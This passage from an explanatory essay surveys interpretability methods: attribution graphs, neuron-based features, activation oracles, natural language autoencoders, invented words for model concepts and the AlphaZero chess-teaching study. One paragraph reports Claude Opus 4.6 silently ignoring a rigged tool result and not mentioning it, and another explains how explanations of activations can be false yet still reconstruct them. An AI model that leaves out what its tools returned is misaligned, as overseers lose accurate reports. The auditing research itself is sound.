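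A much simplified version shows what the graph adds. Let d be 1 if the question contains "Dallas", let c be 1 if it contains "capital", and let f be the model's score for "Austin". Two models could be

two steps: t = 2d, f = 3t + 4c
one step: f = 6d + 4c

Both models give "Austin" a score of 10, and gradient times input gives "Dallas" 6 and "capital" 4 in both, because it adds up the routes. The first model's graph has a node, t, that the second model's graph lacks, with a link of strength 2 from "Dallas" and one of strength 6 to "Austin".

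But the software identifies t only by its position in the network, such as "layer 20, neuron 4711". Until someone works out that t stands for Texas, the graph shows only that there was an intermediate step. In earlier work, researchers interpreted features by hand, looking through texts that activated each one and guessing what the texts had in common.

### Drawing the graph

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, describe a system that does the whole job automatically. Its units are neurons, each of which computes a single number, m, inside one of the model's layers. The system first scores each neuron:

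score of neuron = m · ∂T/∂m

T is the sum of the model's five highest output scores. This is gradient times input again, with a neuron in place of an input. ADAG keeps the neurons whose scores exceed 0.5% of T, and calculates the link from a neuron m₁ to a later neuron m₂ in the same way:

strength of link = m₁ · ∂m₂/∂m₁

ADAG also simplifies the model so that the scores in each layer add up to the output. It treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number, so a step that turns 2 into 6 becomes "multiply by 3". This is exact for the prompt being explained but can be wrong for a different one. ADAG also doesn't trace how the attention modules determine which words to take information from. The graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the question, but not why it was taken from "Dallas".

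### What activates a neuron and what it promotes

People usually label a feature by looking at the passages where it is most active and the tokens it most directly promotes. Arora and colleagues argue that this overlooks influences from far back in the text and effects much later in it. They took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and calculated which tokens had caused their strongest activations. The eight preceding tokens were enough to explain the neurons only in the first three layers.

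ADAG therefore describes each neuron with two lists of numbers, which can include distant tokens:

input profile: xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ for each token i in the prompt
output profile: m · ∂fⱼ/∂m for each likely next token j

A Texas neuron might have an input profile of (0, 1, 5) for "capital", "state" and "Dallas". Its output profile might be (4, 3, −1) for "Austin", "Texas" and "Oklahoma", which means it promotes the first two answers and suppresses the third.

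Many neurons do similar work, so the next step is to group them. ADAG compares two neurons' profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated lists and −1 for opposite ones. It replaces negative values with zero and combines the input similarity a and the output similarity b:

similarity = 2ab/(a + b)

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the result is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. If both neurons respond to "Dallas" but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, b is 0 and so is the result. The system averages these values over all the prompts in which both neurons appear. It then uses spectral clustering, which divides a network into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.

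On a set of questions about state capitals, ADAG almost never put neurons with entirely opposite effects in the same group. When k-means, a standard method, sorted the neurons into 64 groups, about 10% of the pairs within groups were opposites. But ADAG's groups were not sharply separated. Their silhouette score was 0.19, on a scale from −1 to 1 where scores near 0 mean that groups overlap. The researchers also had to choose the number of groups by hand.

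### Writing a label and testing it

One language model, the explainer, writes a label for each group, and another, the simulator, tests it. For the inputs, the explainer sees the prompts with the most important tokens marked and writes a description of what they have in common. The simulator sees the description and the unmarked prompts, and predicts a score for every token. For the outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 does both jobs, using the group's effect on each possible next token. A label's score is the correlation between the true scores s and the predicted scores p:

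r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

where s̄ and p̄ are the averages. Suppose the true scores for "capital", "state" and "Dallas" are 0, 1 and 5. The label "Texan cities" might lead the simulator to predict 0, 0 and 10, which gives r = 0.98. The vaguer label "words about places" might lead it to predict 0, 10 and 10, which gives r = 0.65.

Arora and colleagues compared these labels with human ones on eight groups that people had already chosen for the Dallas question. An expert labeled the groups using the same information as the explainer, and the simulator scored both sets of labels.

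| Group | Inputs, model | Inputs, expert | Outputs, model | Outputs, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.941 | 0.784 | 0.946 | 0.610 |
| Texas | 0.871 | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.951 |
| state | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.810 | 0.477 |
| capital | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.828 | 0.792 |
| location | 0.771 | 0.618 | 0.739 | 0.579 |
| say Austin | 0.437 | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| say a capital | 0.797 | 0.853 | 0.727 | 0.518 |
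| say a location | 0.465 | 0.545 | 0.846 | 0.656 |
| Mean | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.648 |

The model's labels were about as good as the expert's for inputs and clearly better for outputs. However, the explainer wrote 20 labels for each group, and the table reports only the highest-scoring one. In a separate test, going from 5 attempts to 20 raised the scores substantially. The simulator is also a language model, so the scores don't measure how well a person could make predictions from the labels.

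The correlation also can't distinguish between labels that lead to the same predictions. If Dallas is the only Texan city in the prompts, the labels "Texan cities", "the word Dallas" and "large cities in the South" might all get the same score.

### Switching groups off

A stronger test is to set a group's activations to zero and see whether the answer changes as expected from its label. Normally, Llama 3.1 8B gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question.

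| Group switched off | Three most likely answers |
|---|---|
| capital city first token | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2%, TX 0.6% |
| Dallas Texas | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| not [southern capitals] | Austin 98.4%, Texas 1.2%, Oklahoma 0.1% |
| Las Vegas Nevada | Austin 96.9%, Texas 1.4%, "The" 0.7% |

(The word "not" marks a group that suppresses the answers in brackets.)

These results fit the labels well. Without the group that starts the name of a capital, the model answers with the state instead, which is good evidence that it had retrieved Texas before answering "Austin". But "Austin" is still the most likely answer without the "Dallas Texas" group, so some of the support for that answer must come through other paths in the model.

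The labels were less reliable on a question whose answer is Atlanta. The model seems to have given "Georgia" a higher probability than "Atlanta", since switching off groups with little effect left "Georgia" at about 63% and "Atlanta" at about 34%. Switching off "state name bias" made "Atlanta" the top answer, as the label suggests it should. But switching off "not [southern capitals]" lowered "Atlanta" to 26.6%, even though Atlanta is a southern capital. Switching off "Georgia Savannah" raised "Georgia" to 75.8% and cut "Atlanta" to 5.5%, so this group seems to help the model get from the state to its capital, though its label doesn't suggest this.

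The labels are also not very stable. Two appendices appear to list the same groups under different names. For example, Group 3 is "not [western southern capitals]" in one and "not [Arkansas Wisconsin]" in the other.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a simpler method: they give a language model the features' descriptions and ask it to sort them into groups. On questions about capitals, this produced a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. They also labelled 1,000 graphs from completions of Wikipedia text and had a language model pick out the interesting ones for people to review. This approach is quick, but because the sorting model has already learned that Dallas is in Texas, it might group several features as "Texas" even if the model under study uses them for different things. ADAG's grouping avoids this risk because it uses only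 the features' numerical profiles.

### Learned features or individual neurons?

Researchers have to choose the nodes of a graph before they can label them. For several years, they usually chose the features of a sparse autoencoder, the kind of second network that Colin and colleagues used on vision transformers. They hope that each entry in the autoencoder's dictionary has one meaning. But the entries add up only approximately to the model's activations, and their meanings can be less clear than they first seem. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God". It could also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

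Using neurons as features requires no second network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the model's running state. The contributions of a layer's neurons therefore sum exactly to what the layer adds. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons can be about as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. They were testing the traditional objection to using neurons, which is that a single neuron responds to unrelated things, so an explanation would need far more neurons than learned features. ADAG builds on their result.

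*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that most neurons are easy to understand. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which looked like an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata, who had helped to argue that it was one, now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, while another 7% have two related functions and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

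Cammarata says himself that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the analyst includes. It also isn't comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that his team could interpret in 2023, because that figure came from GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a new figure for GPT-2 XL of about 70%, from a sample of 500 neurons, which is still a large improvement. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. The objection has some merit, because an imaginative person can find a common theme in almost any set of examples.

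Looking at what a neuron does to the output can limit the role of imagination. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" in two prompts that have little in common, one about who wrote the fourth Gospel and one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron's automatic description, which covers only what activates it, doesn't mention "John".

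Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested descriptions of neurons in three ways, using a newer Qwen model:

- A judge used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that was possible to repair.
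- A model used the description to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first result is weaker than it sounds, because a description like "Colorado" only has to distinguish Colorado from random subjects, not from a similar one like Utah. The second is more impressive, because the predicted activations have to work inside the model. The second and third results mainly concern strong activations, where descriptions are most precise. Tigges and colleagues have some reason to focus on these, since the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9% when they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run.

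### From activations straight to text

Some newer methods skip the graph and turn a model's activations directly into text. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which long aimed to understand models by breaking them down into components, has shifted its priorities towards research with more immediate uses in safety.

The Jacobian lens, one of the simpler methods, translates activations into single tokens. To do this, it estimates how small changes in a layer's activations would affect what comes later in the model, and averages these estimates over many positions in many texts. On the Dallas question, it would ideally return "Texas" from a middle layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the method by sorting activations into clusters and discarding those that gave noisy results. The new version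 found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and it can write whole sentences. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) lets several models share one oracle, with a small adapter for each model. But training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and nobody knows the full contents of an activation.

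Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way round this. Their method uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation h into a short text, and the second, which sees only the text, tries to rebuild the activation as ĥ. Training rewards both for a small error, and the measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

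FVE = 1 − E[‖h − ĥ‖²] / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose the average is (1, 1), the activation is (3, 1), and the text leads to a reconstruction of (2, 1). The squared error is 1, compared with 4 for simply guessing the average, so the text explains 1 − ¼ = 0.75 of the variance. The trained systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The texts can lead to discoveries that other methods then confirm. In one test, the user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and told it to use a tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's result. The texts suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends with 91" were already active on the original problem, and they influenced the answer more than the "ends in 92" features from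 the tool's result did.

Editing the text can also change what the model does. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the text describing its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time, so the text had included information that influences the output.

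### Are the texts true?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split the texts into separate claims and check each one against what the model had been reading. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that for Opus 4.6, claims about the general theme were right 64% of the time, claims about particular people or things 28%, and claims about details 24%. For example, a text might correctly mention Korean historical records but name a source that doesn't appear in them. Claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers advise reading for repeated themes.

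A description can be false even when it allows a good reconstruction. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on a small Qwen model in which the initial training texts were deliberately false. After full training, the system explained 68% of the variance, but 99.3% of its claims were wrong. A system that started from sensible texts explained 70% after the same training, but only 7.6% of its claims were right, down from 21% before the reconstruction training.

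One reason could be that the texts usually quoted the last token correctly, which may be enough for a fair reconstruction. Another is that falsehoods can carry information if they are consistent. If the first copy always wrote "dog" for cats and "cat" for dogs, the second could learn to reverse this and rebuild the activation perfectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstruction, which is good evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording. But a consistent mix-up of cats and dogs would remain after translation. The experiment used only one small model and relatively little data, and the texts for Opus 4.6 were much more accurate.

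Checking a description against the prompt also can't show how the model interpreted the prompt. Anyone can verify "the question mentions Dallas", but the prompt contains nothing that would confirm "the model is thinking of Texas", and the program that wrote the description could have inferred Texas from Dallas on its own. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tries to reduce false statements by first turning the activation back into the text that the model was reading. A separate language model then answers questions from this reconstruction alone. Readers can see the evidence for each answer, but the second model could still infer "Texas" on its own.

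It helps to test these methods on cases where researchers already know the answer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses fill-in-the-gap sentences that require a known intermediate concept, and compares how well different methods read it from the same activation. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) uses models trained with a secret word they never wrote in their answers. Asking an oracle how confident it was in its guess gave no useful information. Sampling twenty answers and measuring how often they agreed worked much better. Scoring each word on a list of candidates worked best, but an auditor rarely has such a list for a feature that nobody has seen before.

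### What a good label can leave out

A label covers only the part of the computation that the method has kept. A description that explains 70% of the variance leaves out 30%, which may include the part that mattered for a particular answer. ADAG drops every neuron that contributes less than 0.5% of the output score. In principle, 300 neurons could contribute 0.2% each, or 60% in total, without any of them appearing in the graph. Removing weak activations had little effect in Tigges and colleagues' tests, which suggests that this is unusual, but their figure is an average over many texts. Nanda similarly worries that explaining some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture.

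The number of groups also affects the explanation. With a few large groups, "Texas" and "Oklahoma" could be combined into "southern states", while with many small groups, the Texas neurons might be split into several groups with slightly different labels. Both sets of labels could predict the scores well, and a reader who saw only one set would probably assume that the model makes the same divisions.

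A label can also predict when a feature is active without describing how the model computes it. "Ends with 91" describes a feature in the arithmetic example well and helps explain why the model ignored the tool, but it doesn't show how the model did the addition. To find that out, a researcher would have to follow the graph back to the features that activated this one, which also need labels.

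## What can be done when no human concept fits the feature?

Renftle and colleagues' spam filter may rely on a number that matches no term people use to describe e-mails, in which case looking for a better label won't help Alice. Researchers have tried inventing words for such features, teaching people the missing concepts, and changing models so that they rely on things people can recognise.

### Inventing a word

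Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, so people need new words for the machines' concepts. They expect differences even when people and machines seem to share a concept. In 2017, for example, researchers at OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked how positive a text was. People may assume from the name that the neuron judges sentiment as they do, whereas an unfamiliar name would remind them to check. Having a word for a concept also lets people build other words from it. English speakers can form "houseboat" and "courthouse" from "house", but without that word they would have to describe a house every time.

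One objection to coining new words is that existing words can describe anything, though at length. Hewitt and colleagues partly concede this, but reply that long descriptions are too cumbersome for communication. Their concession makes their title sound too strong. A new word is a convenient abbreviation when a description exists, and otherwise people still have to learn what it means.

Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between models' concepts and human ones to widen as models grow, because superhuman systems do things that people can't yet do. They disagree with another objection, that growing models will come to share human concepts. They mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol that surprised expert players. Nobody has yet worked out the general idea behind it.

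To teach a model a new word, they add a token with its own embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, and keep everything else in the model fixed. They then collect prompts x that contain the word. Each prompt comes with a chosen response y₁ that fits the intended meaning and a rejected response y₂ that doesn't. For any response y, let

r(y) = ln(p(y|x) / p₀(y|x))

where p is the response's probability now and p₀ its probability before training. Training adjusts the new embedding to reduce

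−ln σ(β[r(y₁) − r(y₂)]) − ln σ(β · r(y₁))

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) and β is 0.2. The first term falls when the chosen response gains on the rejected one. On its own, it would also fall if both became less likely but the rejected one fell further, and in early experiments this made the model's writing deteriorate. The second term counteracts that by rewarding a higher probability for the chosen response. The model behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt leaves the new word out.

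Hewitt and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. In one experiment, the new word replaced "ensure" in instructions such as "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". A larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, supplied the training responses for 700 tasks. For each task, its first attempt was used as the rejected response, and a version revised to the right length was used as the chosen one.

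On new tasks, Gemma never met the length limits with the ordinary word but often did with the new one. When asked for a tiramisu recipe of at least 600 words, Gemma fell 344 words short with "ensure" but reached the target with the new word. Some of the extra length was advice about powdered sugar, which wasn't among the ingredients.

Another new word is used to ask for variety. The researchers tested it by having Gemma guess the correct whole number from 1 to 9. If the guesses were uniformly random, the probability of finding the number within n guesses would be 1 − (8/9)ⁿ, which is 69% for 10 guesses and over 99% for 40. Without the new word, Gemma strongly favoured 5 and 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance. With the word, its guesses varied much more and it needed far fewer of them.

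### Does controlling a model show understanding?

In these experiments, people taught the model to act on length and variety, which they already understood, and nobody learned a new concept from it.

Hewitt and colleagues also trained a new word to mean responses that Gemma rates highly. For each of 50 tasks, Gemma wrote seven responses and scored them, and training favoured the highest-scoring response over the lowest. Responses to prompts with "extremely" before the new word then averaged 3.8 out of 5 on Gemma's own scale, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not". The word never appeared with "not" during training, so Gemma had combined the two correctly. When the prompt asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good" in this sense, Gemma refused to give one. The researchers noticed that Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores.

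That is a real finding about the model, but the researchers made it by reading the responses and describing them in ordinary English. The new word may also mean less than it seems to. If many rejected responses were refusals, a word meaning little more than "don't refuse" could have produced similar scores.

Being able to control a model with a new word is therefore weak evidence that a person understands the word. Hewitt and colleagues count a word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful, and they accept that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness. To test understanding, researchers could show people two responses and ask which one fits the new word better, especially in cases where the model's concept of "good" differs from theirs. The training also uses only the model's responses, so a word may not correspond to any single internal feature, and people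 can't use it to tell which features produced a particular answer.

### Teaching chess champions

People can also learn a concept from examples, without having a word for it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that chess players could learn (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023; published in PNAS in 2025). AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves, and it reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without seeing any human games.

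Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk by one of the researchers, describes how they selected the concepts:

1. They compared the moves that the search chose with the alternatives it rejected, and looked for a concept vector v with v · h(chosen) > v · h(rejected) at each step, where h gives the network's activations. If a chosen line has activations (2, 1) and a rejected one has (1, 3), then v = (1, 0) works, because 2 > 1. Unlike TCAV, this method needs no human examples of the concept.
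2. They trained a second network to copy AlphaZero's play in positions where the concept was strong, then tested it on new positions. This removed 96% of the concepts, because the second network had not learned them well enough.
3. They tried to reconstruct each remaining vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept the concepts that AlphaZero's patterns reconstructed better, since these were more likely to be new to people.
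4. Lisa Schut, who had played chess professionally, checked the results by hand.

The participants were four top grandmasters who had all won world championship titles. They first chose moves in a set of positions, then saw what AlphaZero would have played, and then chose moves in new positions. All four improved, even though nobody explained AlphaZero's moves to them. Kim adds that only some of the players improved significantly, and that there were concepts none of them learned.

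In one position, AlphaZero gave up its queen, usually valued at nine points, for a bishop and a knight, which together are valued at six. Players normally accept such a loss only for an immediate gain such as checkmate, but AlphaZero gained long-term control of the board. The grandmasters understood the reason for the trade afterwards, and one called the idea clever.

The study shows that strong players can learn something from AlphaZero, but it's less clear what they learned. Kim's account mentions no control group, so practice or easier positions in the final round could explain some of the improvement. The players may also have learned a general lesson, such as "look harder at sacrifices", instead of the particular concepts. Even with only four players, the researchers could have tested this by including positions that illustrated concepts they hadn't taught. If the players had improved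 just as much on those, learning the specific concepts would not have caused the improvement.

Chess is also an unusually convenient subject because, as Kim points out, ratings show who the best players are and a quiz can show whether they have learned something. In medicine, even good doctors disagree about the right answer. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, treats translation into a form people can understand as the last of four stages, after deciding what the explanation needs to do, locating the concept, and verifying that it influences the model. In the chess study, the translation consisted entirely of examples, and the players had to work out for themselves what the examples had in common.

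### When a path exists but nobody finds it

Teaching usually goes faster when the teacher can connect the new idea to something the learner already knows. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) models explanation as a search for such a connection. In this model, each person's knowledge is a network of related concepts, and the explainer has to find a concept that both people know, with a path from it to the new idea.

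Suppose an engineer wants to explain a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, to a doctor. A good starting point is to compare it to asking several colleagues for a second opinion, which the doctor already knows about. But the engineer may start with the mathematics, and the conversation may end before either of them thinks of the comparison.

In the simplest version of the model, all the explainer's concepts are linked to one another, and the explainer tries them one at a time without knowing which ones the listener shares. If the explainer has N concepts, including the new one, and the listener shares K of them, then

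expected number of attempts = N/(K + 1)

With N = 300, the average number of attempts is 100 when 2 concepts are shared and 10 when 29 are shared. This helps explain why the chess study used world champions, who already knew many related ideas.

An explanation can fail even when K is large, because neither person knows how large it is. Suppose the explainer has 100 concepts besides the new one, and the listener thinks it equally likely that they share 20 of these or none. The listener then gives the first attempt a 10% chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that they share nothing, so after three failures the chance for the next attempt is 6.9%. If an attempt is worth the effort only when its chance of success is at least 7.5%, the listener should now give up. Yet even if they shared 20 concepts, the first three attempts would all fail about half the time. A listener who was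 sure they shared 20 would keep going, because each failure would leave fewer wrong concepts to try.

Truong and colleagues conclude that people may always have to take some of what AI systems tell them on trust. Their model makes explaining easier than it really is in some ways, since the listener accepts a path of any length and nobody is dishonest or unclear. But it also makes explaining harder by assuming that the explainer picks concepts blindly, whereas a good teacher asks what the learner already knows. A program could also easily make many attempts. The model shows how a rational person can miss an explanation that exists, but not how often this happens.

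### Removing what people cannot see

If people can't learn a model's features, developers can try to make the model use different ones. Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations*, did this with networks that distinguish photographs of faces from computer-generated fakes. The fakes differ from real photographs in high spatial frequencies, which are rapid changes in brightness from one pixel to the next. Networks easily detect these changes, which people hardly notice.

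The researchers passed every image through a bilateral filter, which smooths fine patterns but preserves edges. They first tried it on 20,000 photographs of faces. In half of them, they slightly darkened the pixels at intervals of two rows and added a small white square. A vision transformer separated the two halves perfectly, and its heat maps highlighted most of the image but not the square. After they retrained it on filtered images, the maps highlighted the square, and accuracy fell only to 99.8%.

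With fake faces, accuracy fell from 99.97% to 98.57%, which means about 48 times as many mistakes. The retrained network's maps highlighted things people could see, such as mismatched earrings and odd teeth. The original network scored 50% on filtered images, no better than guessing, which suggests that it had relied almost entirely on the fine patterns. This method therefore changes the model's features as well as the map.

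The original network's attribution maps could not have helped much, because no single region of the image contained the evidence. When Wang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 20% of pixels, the network's accuracy stayed at about 99%, but removing a random 20% reduced it to chance. The network used a pattern that ran through the whole image, so removing scattered pixels destroyed the pattern, while removing pixels in one area left most of it intact.

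In a study with 84 people, the maps from the retrained network got 71% of the votes. But participants were asked which map was closer to their own idea of why the face was fake, so the votes measure agreement rather than understanding. Most participants (73.2%) felt they had become better at spotting fakes, though the researchers didn't test whether they had.

Filtering works only if the remaining information is enough for the task. If the fakes had differed from real faces only in ways people can't see, the filter would have removed all the evidence. Developers have to decide in each case whether a more familiar explanation is worth the extra mistakes.

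### Training towards human maps

Another option is to leave the images alone and reward a model for looking where people look. Fel describes a training method that reduces two quantities together, which one can write in outline as

prediction error + λ · (difference between the model's explanation and a person's)

where λ sets how much the second part matters. The models adopted more human strategies and, to Fel's surprise, also became more accurate, so this approach need not involve the loss of accuracy that Wang and colleagues found. Someone does have to collect explanations from people.

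The training must change the model's computation, since the maps come from the model itself, but it need not give the model human features. If the human explanations record only locations, a network can match them perfectly and still detect different features there from the ones people use. Colin and colleagues found that models that relied on the same locations as people were not significantly easier to understand, so this training may not make a model easier to understand either.

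Fel also limits how quickly a model's output can change. A function is 1-Lipschitz if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖x − x′‖

for any two inputs x and x′. If the total difference between two images is 0.1, for instance, their outputs can differ by at most 0.1. A tiny change spread over many pixels therefore can't swing the output, which makes invisible patterns less useful to the model. Fel found a link between this kind of robustness and explanations that agree with human reasoning. The constraint acts on the model itself, so it gives more reason to expect different features than a matching map does, though it doesn't guarantee that people will recognise them.

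### Building the output from the explanation

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, propose models that compute their output directly from the attribution scores. They call an explanation aligned if it directly constructs the prediction, instead of rationalising it afterwards. In their design, called a PiNet, a neural network examines the input x and produces a coefficient πᵢ(x) for each entry zᵢ of a set of features that people can interpret. The output is

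f(x) = a + Σ πᵢ(x) · zᵢ

where a is a constant. Suppose a is 0, the features are (3, 2), and the network produces coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1. The output is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9, and nobody can doubt that the first feature contributed 2.7 of it. But the coefficients depend on x in complicated ways, so they could be quite different for another input. As Lobet and Chiaromonte put it, the black box has moved from the features to the coefficients.

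An aligned explanation can still be useless. Imagine a network that has already computed a score of 10 for an image. If the image has 100 pixels with a value of 1 each, the network can give every pixel a coefficient of 0.1. The coefficients add up to the output, but they don't show how the network arrived at 10. Something like this happened when Lobet and Chiaromonte trained PiNets to report whether an image contained a triangle. A version with a poorly designed final stage was highly accurate, but its maps located the triangles little better than chance.

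A better final stage forced the coefficients to form coherent shapes, and the resulting maps did highlight the triangles. Showing the model outlines of the triangles in 25 training images (3% of the total) improved the maps further without reducing accuracy. Training took about twice as long as for an ordinary network.

The researchers also trained a PiNet on the total numbers of flooded and dry pixels in satellite images to estimate the flooded area. Compared with a network trained on full flood maps, the PiNet had a smaller average error in its counts (1,110 pixels compared with 2,582), but its map overlapped less with the real water (0.256 compared with 0.332, where 1 is perfect).

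A PiNet's map is faithful because of how the model works, which few other methods can guarantee. But this doesn't bring the features behind the coefficients any closer to human concepts. In the triangle experiments, the interpretable features were individual pixels, so the maps showed where the evidence was, but the reader still had to work out that it was a triangle. Lobet and Chiaromonte suggest replacing pixels with more meaningful features, such as measurements that experts already know, but this only works if suitable measurements are available.

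### Could people understand any network?

Choosing between these responses would be easier if researchers knew whether some features are permanently beyond human understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a concept alien if a model depends on it but nobody could ever translate it into terms people understand. Their "principle of explanatory optimism" is the conjecture that such concepts are rare or absent. The strong form holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, and the weak form holds that they can understand most of it.

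Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments that the conjecture is true, and they invite others to prove or refute it. They argue that it matters because research on the insides of networks is unlikely to succeed if most of what it finds is incomprehensible, and because people could in principle learn whatever machines discover if the conjecture is true.

They also compare people to general-purpose computers. Any such computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps people can likewise understand any intelligence of a suitable kind with the help of notes, tools and good explanations. But simulating something is much easier than understanding it. A person could do every multiplication in a small network by hand and still have no idea why it labelled a picture "cat".

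In a longer preprint, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an argument from the philosophy of science. Scientific theories make so many correct predictions that it would be a miracle if they were nowhere near the truth. Neural networks also predict new cases very well, so their internal features probably correspond to real patterns in the world. This is a reasonable argument that the patterns exist, but it doesn't follow that people can grasp them. The fine patterns in Wang and colleagues' fake faces were real and predictive, and people still couldn't see them. People do seem able to understand those patterns once someone plots the frequencies on a chart, so they can learn to understand some features without learning to see them.

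The conjecture is hard to test because its main terms are vague. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not define the class of intelligent systems. A complete record of a network's calculations is always available and proves that the input leads to the output, so they sensibly require explanations to be short. They suggest that the length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters. If it grew with the square root, a network with 100 billion parameters might need an explanation about 316,000 units long. It is unclear what the units are, so an explanation of that length might be manageable or far too long to follow.

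The AlphaZero study shows that people can learn some concepts from machines, which is much weaker than the claim that they can learn all of them. It provides little evidence about most concepts, because the researchers discarded 96% of them before any player saw one. A network had failed to learn those concepts, but a person might have done better. A verbal explanation might also have helped with the concepts that all four grandmasters missed. Failing to teach a concept can't prove that it is beyond everyone, so experiments may never refute the stronger claim.

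Researchers could test something closer to the weak form by choosing at random from a model's important concepts, rather than the most teachable ones. They could then use the best available explanations to teach people these concepts, and compare the results with a control group's. The share of concepts that people learned well enough to predict the model would be a minimum estimate of the share they can understand.
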